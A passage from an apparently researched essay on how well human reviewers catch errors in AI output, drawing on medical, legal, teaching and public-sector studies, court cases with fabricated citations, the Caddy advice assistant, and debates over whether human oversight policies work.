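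Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% of the physicians must have edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have overestimated how carefully these physicians checked the drafts.

The study was small and had no comparison group of physicians writing replies from scratch, so some might have missed the blood clot anyway. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. This suggests that clinicians are more careful in practice than in the simulation, although an edited draft can still contain the original error.

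Training in AI does not solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half could see the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

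Physicians who received only sound advice had an average diagnostic score of 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice in three of their six cases. Those with only sound advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. If both groups did equally well when the advice was sound, the other group put the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

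So most of the physicians probably reached the right diagnosis despite the error, which looks much better than the result for the message drafts. But some never looked at the bad advice, and those who did were forming their own diagnosis rather than approving a finished text. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has since tested a behavioural nudge on 72 similarly trained physicians.

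An older experiment on images found a larger effect. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with an AI's suggested rating beside each one. Twelve of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports similar findings for chest X-rays, where clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

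Experience protected radiologists more fully in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers read brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable when they read them without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each experience group made only 30 readings per condition, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

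A professional who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have reached it independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI generated suggestions for every consultation but showed them to the doctor in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not.

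The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance. More importantly, much of the doctors' agreement with the AI would apparently have happened without its advice, because hard cases can mislead doctors and AI in the same way. Unless an experiment also tests reviewers without the AI's advice, it can measure how many errors get through review but not how many of them the AI caused. For the tenant who needs a correct deadline, a lawyer who wrongly remembers a 28-day period is as dangerous as one who defers to the AI's mistake.

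### Why some reviewers do much better

Other medical studies are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 participants and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. A chatbot interviewed some patients before their appointment and gave the specialist a report that included a preliminary diagnosis. Consultations were 28.7% shorter with the report than without it.

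An automatic classifier could barely do better than chance at distinguishing the specialists' notes on patients the chatbot had assessed from their other notes. If the specialists had been copying the chatbot's assessments, the two sets of notes should have looked different. The diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. These results come from real appointments and are good evidence that the chatbot did not greatly change how the specialists practised.

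This result is weaker evidence that the specialists would have caught a mistake, because Tao and colleagues planted no errors. The chatbot's report contradicted the specialist's notes in only 2.8–5.7% of cases, depending on the part of the record. If the chatbot usually reached the conclusion the specialist would have reached, copying would be hard to detect. The specialists also averaged only 15 seconds on each report, so some may have paid it little attention.

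Human editing of speech-recognition notes gives a more direct measure of how well people correct errors. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith et al., 2026), a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which editing reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This reduction of almost 90% is far better than the physicians achieved with the message drafts.

The tasks differ in ways that could explain this. A doctor who dictated "no chest pain" and sees "chest pain" on the screen can compare the text with what they meant to say. Speech-recognition errors were also common, so editors had good reason to look for them. Many also make a sentence read oddly. The faulty replies to patients were fluent and mostly sensible. To find the errors, a physician had to reconsider the patient's symptoms rather than proofread the reply.

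The specialists in the Chinese trial also examined the patient themselves, so they had information beyond the AI's text. A housing lawyer with the eviction notice and the statute open is in a similar position, while one who sees only the tenant's question and the answer "28 days" is more like the physicians with the message drafts.

Omissions are hard to catch even in good conditions. O'Kane and colleagues report estimates that AI-written notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript, and that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were invented. An editor can check an invented sentence against their memory, but has to recall a missing one unprompted.

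### Why reviewers miss errors

Anchoring is one explanation. A reviewer who reads "28 days" starts from that figure and may not adjust it enough. The study by Cusacovich and colleagues comes closest to testing this directly. It compared doctors who saw a wrong suggestion with doctors who did not, but the result was inconclusive. The physicians who left errors in the drafts they edited also seem to have relied more on the draft than on the patient's message.

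Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer only partly protects reviewers from adopting its errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin conditions. After each answer, the physicians saw the choice made by CORA, an AI system that cites medical texts, and could change their own. In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the right answer. Anchoring on a draft cannot explain these changes, because the physicians had answered before they saw CORA's choice.

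People also check less when checking takes more effort. The most direct evidence is the randomised annotation experiment in the *International AI Safety Report*, in which participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction meant extra work. An American public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that AI research tools often cite real cases for principles the cases do not support, which a lawyer can discover only by reading the case. LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI* reports on University of Wollongong research in which users' initial caution gave way to misplaced trust in polished answers, and verification sometimes took more time than the AI had saved.

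A citation can make checking easier by taking the reviewer to the relevant passage, but it can also make a wrong answer look already checked. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer. Physicians who had been right before seeing a wrong answer from CORA kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

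These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may have been harder in other ways. Their explanation is still plausible, because a passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct. In the tenant's case, the AI might cite a real section of the statute that sets a 28-day period for a different type of notice. A lawyer who only checked that the section contains the figure 28 would approve the answer.

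Reviewers probably also miss errors because errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. They did not test this by giving another group more errors. Reviewers did well on speech-recognition notes, where errors were common, but that could have other causes. If this explanation is right, most planted-error studies overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Errors appeared in 22% of the message drafts, 30% of the mammogram suggestions and half of the flawed recommendations in the Pakistani trial. If only one in 100 deadline answers is wrong, a lawyer could approve answers for days without finding a mistake.

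Workload probably makes these problems worse, but the evidence is indirect. Parasuraman and Manzey linked complacency to handling several tasks at once. Biro and colleagues mention burnout and overwork among physicians, but they did not vary the number of messages or the time available, so we cannot tell from their results how many more errors the same physicians would have caught with fewer messages.

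Finally, a reviewer may feel that the AI shares responsibility for the answer. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with more than 1,300 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's answer, a checklist of what was right and wrong in it, and a suggested score of five out of ten (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). Some teachers saw work that deserved an eight, and others saw work that deserved a two. The researchers told some teachers that the score came from an AI and others that it came from a human colleague.

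When the suggested score was too harsh, teachers' final marks were 22% further from the correct mark if the score was labelled as AI-generated. When the suggested score was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. The work and the suggested score were the same under either label, so the label must have caused the difference. The effort of checking cannot explain it, because the checklist made the correct mark easy to work out.

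The teachers' views of the AI's ability and responsibility statistically explained more than half of the effect. This is consistent with diffused responsibility, but it is weaker evidence than the effect of the label because the researchers measured those views rather than assigning them at random. The teachers generally rated AI as less fair, competent and accountable than a colleague, so people can defer to AI without thinking highly of it. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* adds that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh score. Confidence with technology is therefore different from the experience that protected senior radiologists.

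If lawyers behave like these teachers, they may be more likely to accept a wrong answer that sounds strict than a generous one like "28 days". A lawyer who wrongly approved "your deadline has already passed" could lead a tenant to give up a case they could still defend. Nobody appears to have tested this with legal advice.

### Experiments with legal work

Few controlled experiments test how well legal professionals catch AI errors, and the best ones use law students. One study with practising lawyers had only four participants and did not measure changes in accuracy. John and colleagues surveyed law students and leave open whether professional experience reduces automation bias.

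The most useful legal experiment is in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026). A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant when the defendant has not responded. The researchers worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles to build an assistant that checks debt cases against seven legal requirements, such as whether the claim was brought in time. For each requirement, the assistant gives a recommendation and quotes the passages it relied on from the case file. A reviewer can open the original page before deciding.

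The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Everyone reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each requirement on average, and took 26% less time. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the assistant judged correctly. On six of the seven requirements, they were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone, but this difference was not statistically significant.

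Their success at finding real defects depended on the requirement:

| What students had to check | Cases with a defect | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount requested matches the original complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| The last payment date has support and the claim is in time | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| The debtor's address has support | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| The debt's chain of ownership has support | 6 | 3 | 3 |

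These counts are calculated from the published rates and are small, so differences of one or two cases mean little. The assistant also helped students avoid false alarms. When students rejected a case over the last payment date, they were right 57% of the time with the assistant and 41% without it.

The assistant's citations seem to have worked better than CORA's, probably because they showed the reviewer the fact that mattered, such as the sentence in the complaint giving the date of the last payment. A textbook passage about a disease, by contrast, may leave the diagnosis open. The checklist also made students consider each requirement separately. Tracing the ownership of a debt takes more reasoning, and the assistant did not help students find more defects of that kind.

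The students worked under easier conditions than court staff, who have about four minutes per case and hundreds of other files waiting, but staff have much more experience of these cases. The file also contained everything needed for the decision, so the experiment did not test whether a reviewer would notice that a tenant had forgotten to mention something.

Other legal trials measure the quality of finished work, not the number of AI errors caught. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) found that law students produced better work with either an AI reasoning model or Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources. Vincent AI did not add hallucinations. This is encouraging, but the tool may have made few mistakes, or the students may have removed them.

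In another trial, about 100 law students at Minnesota had 20 minutes to revise their own legal memos with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. The students had the final say, so some apparently accepted changes that damaged good work. The pattern may partly reflect regression to the mean, because a memo that scores unusually well once tends to score lower the next time, whether or not it is revised. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, told Law360 that fatigue and time pressure may also have contributed (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*).

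Law students are an imperfect substitute for experienced reviewers. *Judge AI* (2026) describes experiments by Spamann and Klöhn in which students followed precedent more than judges did and were less influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was. This difference probably matters little for a fixed deadline, which is the same however sympathetic the tenant is. It could matter more if the reviewer has to judge whether a court would excuse a late reply.

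The medical percentages do not apply directly to lawyers, but the reasons for missed errors probably do. A lawyer can also be busy, see mostly correct answers and find it easier to approve a fluent answer than to look up the law. It is reasonable to worry that a lawyer who sees only the AI's answer would catch about a third of errors. That rate is probably too pessimistic for a wrong deadline if the lawyer also has the notice and a quotation from the right statute. The result for the message drafts may still be the better guide to whether a lawyer would notice a missing warning.

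### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

A reviewer can also change a right answer to a wrong one, and a more accurate AI gives the reviewer more right answers to change. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they tended to do better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

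*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in 2023, and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than the physicians who used it. Current models are far more capable, so they are now more likely to exceed their reviewers' accuracy.

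In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians became more accurate after seeing CORA's answers but remained less accurate than CORA alone. They were right 70.8% of the time on their own and 82.6% after seeing CORA's answers, while CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time. With CORA's answers, the physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

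| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| Total | 736 | 608 | 128 |

If we treat the physicians as reviewers of CORA, they corrected 31 of its 92 errors (34%) and replaced 67 of its 644 right answers (about 10%) with wrong ones. Their final answers included 128 errors, 36 more than if a clinic had used CORA's answers unchanged.

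Whether review reduces the number of errors therefore depends on the probability that the AI is wrong (*p*), the catch rate (*d*) and the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils (*h*). Review removes errors at a rate of *p* × *d* and adds them at a rate of (1 − *p*) × *h*. It does more good than harm when

*p* > *h* / (*d* + *h*).

With the physicians' figures, review would reduce errors only if an answer had more than about a 24% chance of being wrong. With a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and spoils one right answer in 200, that threshold falls to 0.6%. Reviewing a deadline answer with a 2% chance of being wrong would therefore increase errors in the first case and reduce them in the second. The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but changing a correct 28 days to 14 usually harms a tenant much less than changing a correct 14 days to 28.

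The physicians probably did worse than typical reviewers would. They had written down their own answers first, and most of the 67 spoiled answers came from physicians who had started with a wrong answer and failed to adopt CORA's right one. The questions came from exams, and the physicians could not look anything up. A lawyer who changes the AI's answer only after finding a statute that contradicts it would spoil far fewer answers. But such a lawyer might also approve more wrong answers, because it is easy to miss a contradiction when in a hurry.

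Part of the problem is that people are not very good at combining their own opinion with the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. When a radiologist and an AI have studied the same image, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used different information.

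Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore make their decisions worse if they already reject too many right answers. In the experiment with CORA, physicians failed to adopt its answer in 36% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and gave up their own answer in 35% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. A general warning would probably lead them to keep more of their own right answers but also to reject more of CORA's.

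Working with AI can still produce better results than working without it, particularly when the AI points to something the reviewer can quickly check. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI support for reading mammograms raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, software that marked possible growths during the procedure raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor can check a marked spot immediately, which is much easier than reconstructing the reasoning behind a diagnosis. However, these trials compared AI support with ordinary care, so they do not show whether the doctors added anything to what the AI could have done alone.

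People also have more to add when they have information the AI lacks. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, contextual information about the patient improved radiologists' performance, but AI predictions did not. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed an algorithm's recommendations about releasing defendants before trial. Extra information helped only the judges who could tell which parts of it mattered. The more successful judges seemed to make better use of details such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, even though having one did little to predict misconduct.

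A lawyer who has the tenant's notice, which the AI did not see, can correct the answer even if the AI knows housing law better. But if the lawyer sees only the question and the AI's answer, changing "28 days" on a hunch may leave the tenant worse off than no review at all.

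## What happens when review is in daily use

Researchers can calculate a catch rate in planted-error experiments but not in everyday work, where nobody knows how many errors there were to begin with. But reviewers in everyday work have real backlogs and real clients, and they do not think they are being tested.

### Fabricated citations in court

Lawyers have to check what they sign, and citations are relatively easy to check, but invented cases still reach the courts. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about them, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually fake citations. Charlotin had identified 1,455 such decisions by mid-May 2026. By 23 November there were 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking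 hallucinations in legal filings*.

The total can only grow, so the quarterly figures are more useful. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. Some of it may reflect delay, because a decision enters the database only after somebody finds it.

Up to late 2025, better models did not reliably prevent invented citations. In their work on citation checkers, Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including obscure ones that take longer to verify. Models have improved a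 lot since then, so Charlotin may well be right about 2026.

Most of these cases provide no evidence about professional review, because no professional was involved. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885 (59%) concerned people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved a lawyer. Entries involving lawyers had risen from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Judges occasionally make the same mistake. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* cites an April 2026 count that included 16 judges. Britain has far fewer known cases. A tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 in October, including suspected cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

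The 587 entries do not show that lawyers are bad at checking AI output, because nobody counts the invented cases that lawyers deleted before filing. If AI had put fake citations into 1,000 draft filings and 587 got through, lawyers would have caught 41% of the affected drafts, but if it had put them into 58,700, the catch rate would be 99%. More than 587 filings with fake citations got through, since courts do not notice every fake. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

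The entries show that lawyers don't always check, even when they have a duty to and can be sanctioned for failing. Liu and colleagues report that lawyers who explain themselves to the court often say they were short of time. When lawyers don't check, the opposing lawyer, the law clerks and the judge have to do it.

### When everyone assumes that someone else has checked

In *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (2026), a California Court of Appeal case, a man had asked a family court for shared custody of a dog called Kyra after his domestic partnership ended. His former partner's lawyer, a cousin working for free, refused in a letter that cited two cases. The first did not exist, and the second had the name of a real case about spousal support but a false date and reference. The former partner repeated the first citation in her declaration to the court, and the man's lawyer replied without noticing anything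 wrong.

The commissioner who heard the case ruled against him. California courts often ask one side's lawyer to write up the order, and here the commissioner asked the man's own lawyer. The draft cited both fake cases in support of the ruling, and the commissioner signed it.

His side pointed out the problem only after the appeal had begun. The cousin first insisted that both cases were genuine and supplied more false publication details for one. When she finally admitted that case did not exist, she said she had found the citation in the trial court's official record and assumed it had "already been vetted". By signing the order, the commissioner had made the fake case look more reliable than it had in the original letter.

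The appeal court agreed that the commissioner should not have relied on invented cases, but it let the order stand because the man's lawyer had drafted the order and never objected. Two people had failed to check the citations on his behalf, and he lost the right to complain about it. A tenant whose reviewer approves the wrong deadline may be in a similar position.

This story is better evidence about how people check citations than about how they check AI, because AI's part in it is uncertain. The former partner said that one of the cases came from an article on Reddit, and the cousin conceded only that some of the false information may have come from AI tools.

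Other appeals suggest that this case was not unique. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, a lawyer filed briefs full of AI-generated quotations and citations. McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion* notes that the opposing lawyer seemed unaware of the fabrications until the court raised them. That was one reason the court refused to make the lawyer who filed the briefs pay the other side's costs.

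Volokh (2026), in *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer*, describes another case, an appeal over a protective order for a child. The opposing lawyer had promptly told the trial judge about the false citations, but the judge relied on a fictitious case anyway.

### Caddy, an assistant with a supervisor

Citizens Advice, the British advice charity, offers a more promising example. It developed Caddy, an AI assistant for its advisers, with i.AI, a British government team. An adviser helping a client types in a question, and Caddy drafts an answer from sources such as GOV.UK and the charity's own guidance. A supervisor then reads the draft. According to *Introducing Caddy*, the adviser sees the answer only if the supervisor approves it, and otherwise sees the supervisor's comments. The Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations (SCVO, 2025) reported in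 March 2025 that supervisors reviewed every draft.

This means two people can check the AI's answer before it reaches the tenant. The supervisor can stop a wrong deadline, and the adviser can ask to see the notice. The adviser's check matters because the supervisor would otherwise know only what the adviser had typed.

Citizens Advice tested Caddy for four to six weeks in six local offices, measuring accuracy, time saved and advisers' opinions. According to Stanford Law School's summary, supervisors approved 80% of the answers, and response times fell from ten minutes to four. In early results from a randomised trial, advisers with access to Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem.

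The speed is impressive, since the four minutes included the supervisor's check. Stanford Law School treats the 80% approval rate as an accuracy rate, which assumes that supervisors approved every right answer and refused every wrong one.

Suppose Caddy drafts 100 answers and the supervisors refuse 20. If those 20 were the only wrong answers, every approved answer is right. But if 30 were wrong and the supervisors caught only 20, the approval rate is still 80%, and ten clients get bad advice that a supervisor approved. Supervisors may also have refused some answers for reasons other than accuracy, such as length. To tell these possibilities apart, Citizens Advice would need someone else to grade a sample of the approved answers without knowing what the supervisors had decided.

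Advisers' confidence does not prove that the advice was right either, because people can be confident in wrong advice. The figure for resolved problems is more encouraging, but an adviser may consider a problem resolved before anyone knows whether the advice was right.

Still, Caddy's supervisors refuse one answer in five, so they are not approving everything. They seem to have had several advantages over the physicians who let errors through in AI-drafted messages. Review was an explicit part of their job, they had trusted sources to compare the draft with, and they saw enough bad drafts to stay alert. The last advantage will fade if Caddy improves.

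Caddy has spread to more than 40 offices since the pilot, and its developers now say it sends answers for human checks when needed, which may mean that supervisors no longer read every draft. If so, the pilot's results do not apply, because a client's protection would also depend on how well Caddy selects the drafts to check.

### Judges with risk scores

American courts have a much longer record of people making decisions with algorithmic advice. Many use risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. The judge is supposed to consider the score but is free to disagree with it.

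In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the default became release without paying money. Megan Stevenson studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed the way they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and this small increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased.

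Many of Kentucky's judges did not follow the defaults, so automation bias does not fully explain their decisions. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. A human who can overrule an algorithm can therefore introduce bias into a decision as well as remove it.

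Virginia had a similar experience with risk scores in sentencing. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), found that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. One reason was judges' leniency with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk.

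Many judges think a young person deserves a lighter sentence, however likely they are to reoffend, and the score takes no account of what anyone deserves, so that leniency shouldn't be counted as a failure of review. There is no comparable reason to depart from a statutory deadline. Bail records also can't show what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They show how often judges overruled the score, but estimating how often the judges were right requires further assumptions. The study of 62 judges described earlier suggests that some of them were right.

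### Civil servants and selective adherence

Judges might be unusual, since they are used to making up their own minds. For *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on how people respond to advice in public-sector decisions. They compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. In each experiment, participants also had information that contradicted the advice.

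None of the three experiments found that people followed the algorithm more than the human expert. In the second, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice about a person when it matched a stereotype of that person's group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It also happened with the human expert's advice, so the algorithm was not the cause.

The experiment with 1,345 civil servants found no preference for the algorithm and no significant tendency to favour stereotypical advice, although people often cite this research as showing that civil servants adhere selectively to algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but we cannot know, because nobody ran the same experiment on civil servants before the scandal.

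The result is also somewhat at odds with the behaviour of the Greek teachers, who deferred more to a harsh mark when they thought it came from an AI. The subject of the decision, the direction of the error and the public mood may all matter. A comparison with a human expert also cannot measure whether people rely too much on advice in general.

### Review in name only

In the Dutch childcare scandal, the tax authority used a model to select benefit applications with a high risk of error or fraud, and a civil servant then reviewed them. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the civil servant received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. The civil servant therefore could not assess the model's reasons, and the score itself gave grounds for suspicion.

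Thousands of families faced wrongful demands to repay their benefits. The model was only part of the cause, since the rules were harsh and officials reclaimed large sums over small mistakes. We cannot tell from this case how many families a better-informed reviewer would have protected from these demands.

Sometimes the reviewer does not open the file. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong investigated the American health insurer Cigna for ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). Cigna's software flagged claims when the diagnosis was not one the company accepted for the treatment, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. Company records showed that doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

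Cigna disputed this account, saying that the process sped up payment for routine claims and that patients had already received their treatment. The software was a simple matching tool, not modern AI. Even if Cigna is right, nobody can weigh a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds. But the figure does not show how many denials were wrong, because a crude rule can still be right most of the time.

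Cigna's doctors may have been doing what the process asked of them. Review can also decay without anyone intending it, simply because there is too much to read. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts this as a constraint. If *V* is the number of items to review in a given period, *L* the time a proper review takes and *C* the reviewers' total time, then proper review of everything is possible only if

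*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

Suppose a supervisor has 400 minutes a day and needs four minutes to check an answer, which is enough time for 100 answers. If 200 arrive, the supervisor must either leave half of them unread or spend two minutes on each. Research on patent examiners, cited by Naito, provides some evidence of what happens when reviewers have less time. Examiners whose promotions came with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

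The decline may be hard to see for a manager who counts only the errors found. Among *V* answers, with an error probability of *p* and a catch rate of *d*, reviewers find *V* × *p* × *d* errors and miss *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*). If 5% of answers are wrong, a supervisor who reviews 100 answers with a catch rate of 80% finds four errors and misses one. With 200 answers and a catch rate of 40%, the supervisor still finds four but misses six.

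Hiring more reviewers has a limited effect if the workload keeps growing. Naito calculates that if work grows 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. The mathematics is sound, but the growth rates are assumptions. Naito also limits the argument to areas where anyone can submit work, such as court filings. Citizens Advice has more control over its reviewers' workload because it decides how many advisers use Caddy.

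### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks that failures like these should change policy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that they all assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong and correct it, and that, on the evidence, people mostly cannot.

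Green's second claim is that oversight is harmful as well as ineffective. An agency can reassure the public about a faulty or controversial tool by pointing to the official who has the final say, which makes the tool easier to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official, who had little chance of preventing it.

The Dutch case fits this well, because the manual check made the system look safer than it was. So does the dog dispute, in which a lawyer trusted a fake case because it had been through a court. It is harder to show that oversight policies cause agencies to adopt bad tools, because one would need to know what the agencies would have done without the policies. Some would no doubt have used the same tools with no human involved.

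Green proposes to move the main safeguard from the individual official to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under this rule, the Dutch tax authority would have had to show that officials could spot the model's mistakes without knowing the reasons for its scores, which it probably could not have done.

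Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), accept that the law often puts people in the loop without considering what they can do there. But they point out that, besides correcting errors, a human can explain a decision, treat the person affected with respect, take responsibility or slow a process down. Someone facing eviction may reasonably want to talk to a person even if that person is no more accurate than the machine.

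This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it does not rescue oversight as a protection against wrong advice.

Johann Laux answers Green's objection more directly in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He agrees that overseers are often unreliable, because they may lack competence or have bad incentives. He proposes designing oversight on the assumption that they will sometimes fail. Democracies do not trust officials to behave well either, so they divide power, limit terms of office and let courts review decisions. Laux would apply similar principles to the people who oversee AI. For example, a service might have a second reviewer recheck some of the first one's approvals.

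Both sides would reject a policy that adds a human reviewer without checking that review works, and Green would allow human oversight where there is evidence that it does. They disagree about how often such evidence will turn up. Green has the stronger case on tasks like predicting crime, where reviewers rarely learn whether they were right and have little to check the prediction against. He seems too pessimistic about tasks with a checkable answer. The law students who reviewed default judgments caught most of their assistant's mistakes when they had the case file, and looking up a notice period is at least as easy as much of what they did.

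Green's proposal concerns government agencies, so it would not apply to a private company's chatbot unless lawmakers extended it. Like other systemic oversight, approval in advance also cannot correct the particular answer a tenant receives.

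## Arranging the review and returning the answer

In both experiments, the researchers decided what the reviewers would see. The law students who reviewed debt cases had the whole file, while the physicians who let errors through had a patient's message and a fluent draft. A service that has a lawyer check its answer to the tenant must also decide what the lawyer sees. Its other decisions include who the lawyer is, how long the check may take and what the tenant reads in the meantime.

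### Who should review

According to Gaube and colleagues, reviewers need authority, an understanding of the situation, relevant skills and a willingness to act. A licence is evidence of the skills but not of the other three.

Moderate experience may not be enough for a reviewer to resist a wrong AI suggestion. Sánchez reports that in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 81.3% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong. Beginners did only slightly worse. If housing law is similar, a recently qualified solicitor may add less protection than the title suggests.

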